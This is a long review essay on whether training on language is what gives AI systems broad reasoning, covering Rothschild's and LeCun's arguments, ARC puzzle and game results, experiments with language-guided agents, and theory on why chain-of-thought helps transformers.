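### A model that stops at 1911

Training a model only on old text keeps the form of language and most of the content but leaves out later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the model succeeded, it could not have found the theory in its training text.

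But a model that succeeded would have started from centuries of accumulated physics, as Einstein did, so its success would not show that it had reasoned from language alone. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and had calculated that gravity should bend light. Mathematicians had described curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Seeing how these ideas fit together and finding equations that nobody had written would still be a great achievement.

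Failure would be harder to interpret, because there is much less old text to train on. The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich has trained models with 4 billion weights on text written before various dates, starting with 1913. Each was trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as Olmo 3. A model of that size might fail to discover general relativity because it is too weak to do any advanced physics. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, researchers would have to show that the model could solve hard problems that physicists of the time had already solved.

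Later knowledge can also leak into the experiment. A scanned book with an old date may have a modern introduction, and a few pages about curved spacetime could ruin the test. Whoever writes the prompts also knows the answer, and can give it away by asking about the right combination of facts.

### Are models a cultural technology?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models are better understood as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered than as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a model is somewhat like a library, and whether it is intelligent may be the wrong question to ask.

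The evidence on training data partly supports the view that the ability comes from what people have written. Structure without content has given networks only a limited head start, and the documents that help models with mathematics often explain methods. But knowing where an ability comes from does not settle what the ability is. People learn algebra from teachers and textbooks, and we still say that they can reason about equations. Likewise, if a model can apply a method to a new problem, having learned the method from a textbook does not mean that the model only retrieves what people have written.

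Rothschild attributes more of the ability to language itself. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, roughly as much as 30 seconds of low-quality video. Language can be this compact because it records the facts that people care about and leaves out most other details, which is why Rothschild thinks it makes general reasoning tractable. But the novel is compact partly because language has words such as "army" and "marriage", and partly because Tolstoy chose to mention what he thought mattered.

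Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten regard vocabulary itself as accumulated culture, so they would not separate language so sharply from what people have written in it. Number words, for example, have changed over many generations. Borchmann (2025) notes in *Language Models Model Language* that the Latin word for 18 meant "two from twenty", while the Italian *diciotto* means "ten and eight". Speakers replaced an awkward form with one that follows the same pattern as smaller numbers.

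If this is right, the top right cell of the table is not a fair test of language. Bracket languages remove the vocabulary along with the facts, and so remove much of what Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten think makes language useful. Their view is therefore consistent with the modest results from bracket languages. It also fits Sinha's finding that a model can learn a great deal from real words in the wrong order. But words alone are not enough, since the model trained on randomly drawn words did little better on most of the tasks than one with no pretraining. The important factor seems to be which words people use together, which depends partly on the language and partly on the world.

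Borchmann removes the division between language and what people have written in it. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as everything that people say and write. Under this definition, a model trained on ordinary text has learned from language whether it picked up a verb ending or a method of proof. This makes the claim that language produces general ability easier to accept but less interesting, because the claim no longer distinguishes what English contributes from what physicists have written in English.

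The mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are the best evidence against a purely cultural explanation, because nobody had written these answers down. The results are consistent with a weaker version of the cultural view, in which people supply the concepts and methods and a model can use them to reach new results, as human mathematicians do. Farrell and colleagues could accept this, since print and markets also help people produce things nobody had made before.

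The proofs are weaker evidence of how much a model can learn from text alone, because the systems had extensive post-training. A mathematician also helped guide the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

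## Can systems trained without language reason as broadly?

As of December 2026, no system trained without language reasons as broadly as the best LLMs. Some non-language systems do well at one kind of task, such as grid puzzles or picking up objects, and one learns new tasks in a simulated world about as fast as people do. It is unclear whether LLMs lead because of language, since they have also had far more computing power and money.

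### Rothschild's comparison

Rothschild compares LLMs with AI systems trained without language. LLMs make reasonable inferences about physics, numbers, social life and much else. Systems that recognise faces, drive cars or play Go can be excellent, but each does one job. He denies that this is simply because engineers designed them that way. Companies have worked hard on playing video games and on predicting how a video will continue, and both tasks call for many kinds of reasoning. Yet in 2024, when he was writing, game-playing systems needed hundreds of hours of practice at each new game, and no video system was comparable to GPT-4. His definition of reasoning doesn't favour language either, since psychologists routinely test reasoning in infants and animals.

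His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. If someone steals your bicycle, a friend could write "your bicycle has been stolen" or send you a 15-second video of the theft.

Sentence: 24 letters × 8 bits = 192 bits

Video: 15 seconds × 100,000 bytes per second × 8 bits = 12,000,000 bits

The video is 62,500 times as large as the sentence, or about 54,000 times if we count spaces. It also shows details such as what the thief looked like and how the lock broke, but you may only need to know that the bicycle is gone. The extra detail also makes learning harder for a network. To predict the next frame, it has to forecast shadows and passers-by, while a network that predicts text only has to choose from a fixed list of tokens. Rothschild concludes that language makes general inference tractable, meaning that networks can learn it with the computing power we have.

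The calculation shows that text is a compact way to convey one fact, but not that video is 62,500 times as hard to predict. As Rothschild notes, the difficulty depends less on the number of possibilities than on how probability is spread among them, and most frames are almost the same as the one before. The sentence is also short only because the reader already knows what bicycles and theft are.

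A network can also learn to discard detail without language, as a face-recognition network does when it learns to ignore lighting. Rothschild accepts this and says only that networks that do all the abstraction themselves have not yet reached general reasoning. His argument therefore rests on what such systems have achieved rather than on file sizes.

The two results that would refute him are a system that continues videos with a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers, and one that learns new games as fast as a person does. Either system could have had any amount of prior training, as long as none of it involved language.

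### Video models

Google's Veo 3, released in 2025, turns a picture and a written instruction into a video. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it could solve visual problems it had no specific training for. When they showed it small mazes and asked for a video of the way through, at least one of its ten attempts was right for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. These results cannot show what a network learns from video without language, because Google trained Veo 3 on videos with captions written by its Gemini models, and users direct it in words.

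Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, is a cleaner test because its main training used more than a million hours of video and no text. The network learns by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a clip instead of their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. After Meta trained it further on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

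An earlier version of V-JEPA could tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones 98% of the time on one test. This contradicts Rothschild's statement that no network learns intuitive physics from video alone. But on a harder test that Meta released with V-JEPA 2, video models did little better than guessing, while people were almost always right. Meta also had to connect V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to make it answer questions about a video.

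Rothschild added in May 2026 that systems like V-JEPA 2 would call for discussion but would not change his basic argument. That seems fair, because moving objects and spotting impossible events are both physical reasoning, and nobody has shown that these networks are comparably good at reasoning about numbers or people's beliefs.

### Small networks on grid puzzles

François Chollet's ARC puzzles are useful for studying reasoning without language because they contain no words. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

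The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million weights, roughly an eighteenth as many as the smallest GPT-2, and was not trained on any text. ARC Prize says it starts with a draft answer to a puzzle and improves it up to 16 times. At each step, it repeatedly updates its internal numbers using the puzzle, the draft and the numbers themselves, then revises the draft. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports a better score with a simplified version. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. CompressARC has no earlier training and learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

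AlexNot, the program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, using basic concepts that people wrote into it. At the other extreme, Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) used an LLM with 176 billion weights, which wrote and tested its own programs for transforming the grids. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) mentions a network with 76 million weights that its developers trained from scratch, apparently without ordinary text.

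| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (76,000 weights) | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| TRM (7 million weights) | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified TRM | 50% | 8% |
| AlexNot (no neural network) | – | 13% |
| Network trained from scratch (76 million weights) | – | 36% |
| Frieder's LLM system (176 billion weights) | – | 87% |

The scores come from different collections of puzzles, so small differences mean little. It matters more that the recursive networks train on example pairs from the same puzzles they will have to solve, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. Software expands each puzzle into 1,000 versions by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. The answers stay hidden, but the network has a long time to learn each puzzle's rule beforehand, whereas a person has to work it out during the test.

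Some image-based networks also train on hundreds of thousands of extra software-generated examples. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that these networks' scores do not establish what kind of reasoning each puzzle requires. All these networks are narrow, and even one that solves half of ARC-AGI-1 can only do grid puzzles.

Even so, predicting text does not seem to be enough for these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they had learned from vastly more data than TRM. LLMs improved when developers trained them to reason before answering. Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. The foundation suspects that companies trained their models on such puzzles, because Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning without being given it.

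### Learning an unfamiliar game

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, comes closest to the second result that would refute Rothschild. It learned by reinforcement in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world's rules, such as what two objects turn into when they touch, vary across more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. After billions of steps of practice, the agent improved at new tasks over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. It was trained without English and received its goals in a simple symbolic code.

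This shows that a system can learn quickly by trial and error without natural language. But all the tasks share one world, one set of controls and similar rules, so the agent could not have gone on to learn chess. Rothschild asks for a system that can learn almost any game.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, tests a wider range of games, although they are all simple and turn-based. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. Nobody explains the rules, or even the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. The basic score for a level is

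(actions a typical successful person needs ÷ actions the model takes)².

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores only 1%, so blind experimenting earns almost nothing.

StochasticGoose, the leading system in the six-game preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, had no language. It was a convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained by reinforcement learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%, while most human players succeeded. The rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025), which gave it plenty of opportunity to experiment.

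LLMs have since moved far ahead. The figures below are for private games, and the second column gives results when software lets a model keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

| Model and date of result (2026) | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
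| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI system can therefore learn new games at human speed, at least games of this kind, which Rothschild had written that none could do. But GPT-6 Astra is an LLM with extensive post-training, so its performance does not refute the claim that broad reasoning requires training on language.

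The low scores of early 2026 also made LLMs look worse at reasoning than they were. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level. The same model had scored 0.4% on the private grid games. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier, the text versions lost some of the spatial logic, and *DiG-bench* did not count efficiency in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

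The successful systems reduce a game to a description much smaller than its pictures. GPT-6 Astra described the games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had LLMs write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened, and use it to plan.

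This supports Rothschild's view that reasoning is easier in a compact medium. But a program is not natural language, so the benefit may come from compactness rather than language itself. Rothschild replies that other notations, such as chess notation, are too limited for general reasoning. That is true of chess notation but less clearly true of a programming language, which can describe the rules of any of these games. Still, these models learned to program partly from human-written text, much of it in English.

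### LeCun's case for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, known for inventing the convolutional network, thinks AI companies rely on the wrong kind of data. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers LLMs useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but does not expect them to lead to real intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. It has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

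In an interview that IT之家 reported in November (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026), Yann LeCun compared what an LLM reads with what a child sees by age four.

Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second = 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model and the data a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes alone each come to about 100 terabytes. The text is almost everything publicly available on the internet, and a person would need thousands of years to read it. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. In Seoul in October, he gave driving as an example, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

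Bytes measure how much data arrives, but not how much of it is useful. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as many bytes as 2,400 copies of *War and Peace*. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. So the amount of visual data a child receives cannot explain why the child becomes intelligent.

The comparison still has some force. A learner can discover how the world works only from patterns that repeat, so repetitive video has some value. A child watches hundreds of things fall, spill and roll under furniture, and few people write such events down. But LeCun's conclusion applies only to learning from text, and leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro now learn from other kinds of data too.

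LeCun and Rothschild also agree about why video is hard. Rothschild quotes a 2024 lecture in which LeCun wrote that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". That is why V-JEPA, which came out of LeCun's work at Meta, predicts summaries instead of pixels. Both think a system has to throw away most of the detail before it can reason. Rothschild argues that language has already done this, while LeCun wants networks to learn to do it from video. LeCun's approach needs more work, since Tech Times reports that preprints from his own circle in May 2026 found current world models brittle.

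### Language or investment?

LLMs have had far more resources than other systems. Frieder's LLM has about 25,000 times as many weights as TRM. AMI has a billion dollars, which is a lot for a new company, but Tenenbaum describes the bet on language as one for people with a trillion. A language-free system with the same resources as an LLM might reason much more broadly than any that exists today.

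Money is probably not the whole explanation, however. Companies invested so heavily in LLMs partly because early ones had already shown unusual breadth. Self-driving cars and game-playing programs have also attracted large investments but remained narrow. A shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation either, because video is plentiful.

Even if language data is the main reason language-trained systems lead, the cause may be what people have written rather than the compactness of language. A repair manual can explain why a mechanic does something, which a silent video cannot. The evidence is therefore stronger for Rothschild's observation that all broad reasoners have learned from language than for his explanation of it.

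Researchers could test the explanation by training two identical networks on the same silent video, with subtitles and signs removed. One network would also get plain written descriptions of what the video shows, which would have to leave out reasons and background knowledge. Both networks would then attempt new tasks that don't involve words. If the network with descriptions did much better, neither a larger budget nor other people's reasoning could explain the difference.

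## Does language help an artificial agent abstract and generalise?

In several experiments, artificial agents given language learned faster and coped better with new situations than otherwise similar agents without it. These experiments are the closest available test of whether language contributes causally to general ability. Most of the benefit seems to come from how descriptions group situations together and leave out detail, which a computer program can sometimes do too.

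Most of the learners are small networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Several had no pretraining on text, so their results provide little direct evidence about LLMs.

### Descriptions as hypotheses

A learner with only a few examples can find too many rules that fit them. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) restricted the choice to rules that can be put into words. In one task, a network sees four pictures that share a visual concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and decides whether a fifth picture fits. In another, it sees how a hidden rule changes five words and must apply it to a sixth.

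The network first practised on thousands of similar problems that came with descriptions. The test problems had none, so it had to write its own. One part of the system proposes descriptions, and another uses each description to predict the answers to the examples. The system keeps the description *w* with the lowest

Σ loss(prediction for example *i* using *w*, correct answer for example *i*),

and applies it to the new picture or word.

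| Correct answers on test problems | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or leaving the word unchanged | 50% | 18% |
| Practice without descriptions | 64% | 62% |
| Learns to predict descriptions in practice, but does not use them to answer | 64% | 59% |
| Searches for a description and uses it to answer | 70% | 76% |

Searching among many descriptions was important. On a separate set of word problems, a system that could propose only one description scored 66%, the same as the system without language. With 100 descriptions to choose from, it scored 80%. The search also helped when the descriptions were regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text, instead of English. The system then scored 60% with one attempt and 76% with 100.

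Language also helped in a simulated treasure hunt, where the treasure always lies in the same position relative to some landmark. The agent sees no sign that landmarks matter, but the descriptions it learned from while practising mention them constantly. An agent that tried out behaviour matching possible descriptions earned higher rewards sooner than one that started without language. The task resembles the one in which people find a hidden object by combining "left" with "the blue wall".

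*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) develops the same idea with a pretrained LLM. Its method translates descriptions into Python so that a computer can check them against the examples. The paper found that an LLM of that time did not infer rules effectively on its own, which fits the finding that a single unchecked description is of little use.

### Explanations that point to what matters

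Agents trained only by reward often settle on whatever feature is easiest to see. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether language could prevent this. They placed agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. For example, one object might be the only green one, while every shape, size and texture appears twice. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects to see which difference counts.

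Some agents also learned to predict sentences about the objects' features and about why a choice was right or wrong. These agents solved more than 90% of the problems, even though they received no sentences during the test. Agents trained without the sentences did worse, and in a three-dimensional version they barely beat chance. Learning to reconstruct the whole image did not make up the difference, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. Sentences about a different room did not help either.

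In another experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agents with three objects, one unique in colour, one in shape and one in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and those trained with explanations that mentioned only texture chose by texture about as reliably. Language determined how the agents generalised, even though they had all been trained with the same rewards.

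Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In a four-round task, only one kind of difference earned a reward, and the agent had to discover which. In the first three rounds, it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and then see whether picking the odd one out earned a reward. The fourth round was worth ten times as much. Agents trained with explanations learned to use the early rounds as experiments, but agents trained without them could not learn the task.

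During training, however, these explanations named the relevant feature. The comparison agents had to work it out from rewards alone, so they lacked useful information as well as language. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the same features in a non-linguistic form would probably work too.

### Deciding what is new

An agent that rarely receives a reward may never stumble on the right behaviour. One remedy is to reward it for novelty:

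total reward = task reward + β × novelty,

where β sets how much novelty counts. The difficulty is deciding what counts as new. If novelty means an unfamiliar image, an agent could watch static on a television forever, because the pattern is always different. A person would describe every one of those patterns as a television with no signal.

In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) measured novelty using captions from the simulator. In a simulated house, agents learned to lift objects 33% faster with this measure than with a comparable one based on images.

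Tam and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the captions mattered by assigning them to scenes according to arbitrary visual similarities, keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents given these mismatched captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents using images, but they failed at the harder tasks of putting an object in a particular place and finding a hidden toy. Sorting scenes into fewer groups therefore gives some benefit, but harder tasks require groups that correspond to real differences.

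Accurate captions are available in simulators but not in the real world, so Tam and colleagues also measured novelty with image networks pretrained on captioned pictures. The agent itself learned from scratch and never saw a caption. It needed less practice to learn the tasks. Sample efficiency rose by 50–70% for lifting and placing objects and by 18–38% for finding them, depending on the pretrained network. In a simulated city, agents using this measure covered twice as much ground as those using ordinary visual novelty.

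As a control, the researchers used a network pretrained to classify photographs by the single object they show. This network helped with lifting and placing but made finding things harder, which suggests that networks learn more about complex scenes from full captions than from one-word labels. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of language, because labels are also language and the networks were trained on different pictures.

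GPT-6 Astra succeeds at unfamiliar games, but we can't tell whether language is the reason, because no version of it had the same training without language. A cleaner test, for a robot, would run the same controller with each of two image networks, one pretrained on pictures with captions and the other on the same pictures without them.

### Goals nobody has set

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk to themselves to plan what they are doing, and do so more when a task is hard. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that uses language in a similar way. It moves around a simple world of animals, plants and furniture, while a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved. IMAGINE had no pretrained language model and received no external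 rewards. It learned to judge whether a sentence described what had happened, and used that judgement to reward itself.

The agent invents goals by swapping words. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal nobody has mentioned, and practise it.

Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals the caregiver had never described, compared with 51% for the same agents without this ability. For example, the caregiver had described growing animals, which works with either food or water, so the agents at first brought plants food as often as water. Plants need water, and the agents gradually learned to bring it by practising the goal of growing a plant, which they had set themselves.

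Random strings of words made agents explore more but did not improve their success on new goals. The effect of invented goals also depended on the network's design. When Colas and colleagues used a network that processed the whole scene at once instead of each object separately, the success rate was 15% with invented goals and 17% without. To benefit from recombining words, an agent needs a way to apply what it knows about one object to another.

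Colas and colleagues did not test whether the combinations had to be linguistic. A code with one symbol for the action and another for the object would allow the same swaps.

### Words or abstractions?

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) directly compares words with programs as ways to give an artificial agent human inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others when the evidence allows both. People, for example, expect lines and symmetrical shapes.

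The agent uncovers tiles on a 4 × 4 board, trying to find all the red tiles while revealing as few white ones as possible. Some boards came from volunteers, who had filled them in tile by tile so that each followed a very simple rule. Others came from a neural network that had learned the statistics of the volunteers' boards. People did better on the volunteers' boards, but an agent trained only by reward did better on the network's boards, even though it had practised on the volunteers' boards.

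The researchers then had agents predict a numerical summary of each board's description while they played. The descriptions came in four kinds.

| | Spells out every detail | Uses general concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A list of the red tiles by row and column: no human-like bias | People's own descriptions: human-like bias |
| Programs | Basic drawing commands: no clear bias | Basic commands plus routines learned from other boards: human-like bias |

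Here a human-like bias means doing better on the volunteers' boards than on the network's. Only descriptions with general concepts produced this bias, whether they were in words or code. The program-writing software found its routines by looking for reusable pieces of code. One routine drew what people called a "U shape", so the software reached the same concept without any language.

A pretrained RoBERTa model converted both kinds of verbal description into numbers, so knowledge from its pretraining alone cannot explain why only people's descriptions worked.

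Natural language still has a practical advantage. Kumar and colleagues had to write a set of basic commands for these boards and would need another set for a different kind of problem, whereas English already has words for lines, debts and thunderstorms. This supports Lupyan and colleagues' view of vocabulary as a stock of ready-made abstractions, but it does not show that language is their only possible source.

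### When language misleads

The same influence that makes language useful can also mislead an agent. Lampinen's agents chose by texture when their explanations mentioned texture, although the rewards gave no reason to prefer it. An explanation that named an irrelevant feature would presumably have influenced them just as much. Kumar's agents became worse at the network's boards as they became better at the volunteers' boards, because human expectations did not suit the network's boards. Lampinen and colleagues warn that simple explanations could do harm in subjects that people do not understand well, such as protein structure prediction.

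Language can also describe things that cannot happen. Only about 45% of the goals that IMAGINE invented were achievable; for example, it sometimes tried to feed furniture. It still did better on new goals with this many impossible ones, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant when Colas and colleagues increased the proportion of impossible goals.

People's descriptions are not always good either. In the word-changing task, volunteers sometimes wrote that they had no idea what the rule was. The system scored 75% when it used their descriptions and 80% when it found its own.

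The best way to supply language is also unclear. Lampinen's agents benefited from predicting explanations but not from receiving them as input, possibly because a network can ignore its inputs more easily than something it has to predict. In Andreas and colleagues' experiments, prediction alone did not help on the test problems, and to benefit, the system had to use the descriptions to choose its answers. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of image classification that found the reverse. So when a system does not benefit from language in one set-up, language might still help it in another.

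### Translating language into a world model

Tenenbaum wants to use language differently. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, uses an LLM to translate sentences into a probabilistic program that describes how a situation could arise and how likely each possibility is. Other software then uses the program to do the reasoning.

Suppose you hear that Josh beat Lio at tug-of-war, then beat Alex, then beat the two of them together. How likely is Gabe, a newcomer, to beat Josh? The program gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a level of laziness between 0 and 1. The LLM, OpenAI's Codex, turns each sentence into a condition and the question into a query. The software then proceeds as follows:

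1. It draws random strengths and levels of laziness, and simulates the matches.
2. It discards every simulation that contradicts what you heard.
3. It counts how often Gabe wins in the simulations that remain.

With 1,000 such simulations, the software put Gabe's chance of beating Josh at 23.9%. If Gabe then wins, it raises its estimate of his strength, but by less if you have also told it that Josh tends to slack off. The answers are consistent because they all come from the same model of the tournament. But the paper offers worked examples rather than a systematic test, and its authors had written the rules of tug-of-war into the program beforehand.

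Tenenbaum describes a later test in which people read about stacks of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which colour would mostly fall off if somebody bumped the table. An LLM translated the descriptions into code for a physics simulation. The simulation's results predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier simulation based on pictures did. Tenenbaum contrasts this with a January 2025 study in which LLMs that can process images poorly matched people's judgements about whether towers of blocks would stay up. The comparison is unfair because those models had to interpret pictures and had no physics simulator.

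A human designer cannot write a world model for every situation, so Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had the LLM write it. Using everything a person knows would require far too much computing, so their system relies on the approximation

P(answer | problem, all background knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small model built for this problem).

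Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, lists the factors that might matter, sketches how they affect one another, and turns the sketch into a program. The researchers compared the system with people on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the last of three experiments, they added other volunteers' remarks, which no designer had planned for, including one that a player had a stomach virus.

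In all three experiments, the system matched people's judgements better than the same LLM did when it answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. Its judgements agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. However, the system's prompts included worked examples from other sports, while the LLM alone received only the stories and the participants' instructions, so some of the advantage may have come from the examples. The study also measured whether the judgements agreed with people's, not whether they were correct. It used Llama 3.1, which is far weaker than the reasoning models of 2026.

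Tenenbaum presents such systems as a way to use LLMs as models of language while something else does the thinking. That description fits the first tug-of-war program well, but the later system less well. In the later system, the LLM has to supply the information that a stomach virus makes people weaker and that weaker players tend to lose. It also scores its own drafts before the other software calculates any probabilities. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of reasoning about an unfamiliar situation, and in this system that ability comes from a network trained mostly on text.

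## Do reasoning models think in language?

Reasoning models do some of their work in the text they write and some in activations that never become text. Writing lets a model store intermediate results, though any set of symbols could serve that purpose. Language seems to matter mainly because models learn from people's writing which steps are worth taking.

### Why writing steps helps

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. A layer can do many calculations at once, but only later layers can use the results. A model that answers immediately therefore has no more steps for a hard question than for an easy one.

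Take (5 − 2) × (4 + (6 − 1)). A model that writes out its work might produce these lines:

| Written line | Operation just completed |
|---|---|
| 3 × (4 + (6 − 1)) | 5 − 2 |
| 3 × (4 + 5) | 6 − 1 |
| 3 × 9 | 4 + 5 |
| 27 | 3 × 9 |

The model could do the two subtractions in the same layer, but it can't add 4 + 5 until it has computed 6 − 1, and it can't multiply until it has computed 4 + 5. With enough nested brackets, it runs out of layers. Writing down intermediate results avoids this, because the model reads each line back in and starts again from the first layer. A 60-layer model that writes 100 tokens can pass a result through as many as 6,000 layers.

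Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that writing out intermediate steps helps transformers solve arithmetic problems and systems of linear equations. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate some long arithmetic expressions unless its size grows faster than any power of the expression's length. This result assumes a widely believed conjecture that some calculations cannot be done in a constant number of parallel rounds. But a network with only five layers and a fixed width can evaluate the expressions if it writes out the steps. In experiments, small transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on worked steps learned to solve the problems, including longer ones than they had trained on.

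In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a model gains from writing out steps, depending on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that split into calculations done side by side |
| About log *n* (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Little more, if anything; it still can't tell in general whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
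| About *n* | Follow any process with a limited number of states, such as which of five cups hides a ball after *n* shuffles |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of *n* |

These theorems concern what a slightly idealised transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find. They also don't depend on language. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that such proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer and use the written tokens to record that computer's state. The theory therefore explains why a model benefits from external memory, but not why the memory should contain English.

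### Dots instead of words

A model that writes 100 dots before answering also does more computation than one that answers at once. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether the dots help. Their network had to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are ignored. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes. In 10, 73 and 27, the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits, and 10 counts as zero without the carry.

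A small network had to decide whether any three numbers in a list of 12 three-digit numbers added up to a required total. When it answered immediately, it was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. With dots before the answer, it was right 100% of the time. It can use each dot to add a different pair of numbers and then check whether any third number completes the total.

Dots can't replace a long chain of steps. They let a network do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. The network also had trouble learning to use dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, it did no better than without them. It succeeded when half the examples included the written-out sums of the pairs, but examples in which each step depended on an earlier one generally did not help.

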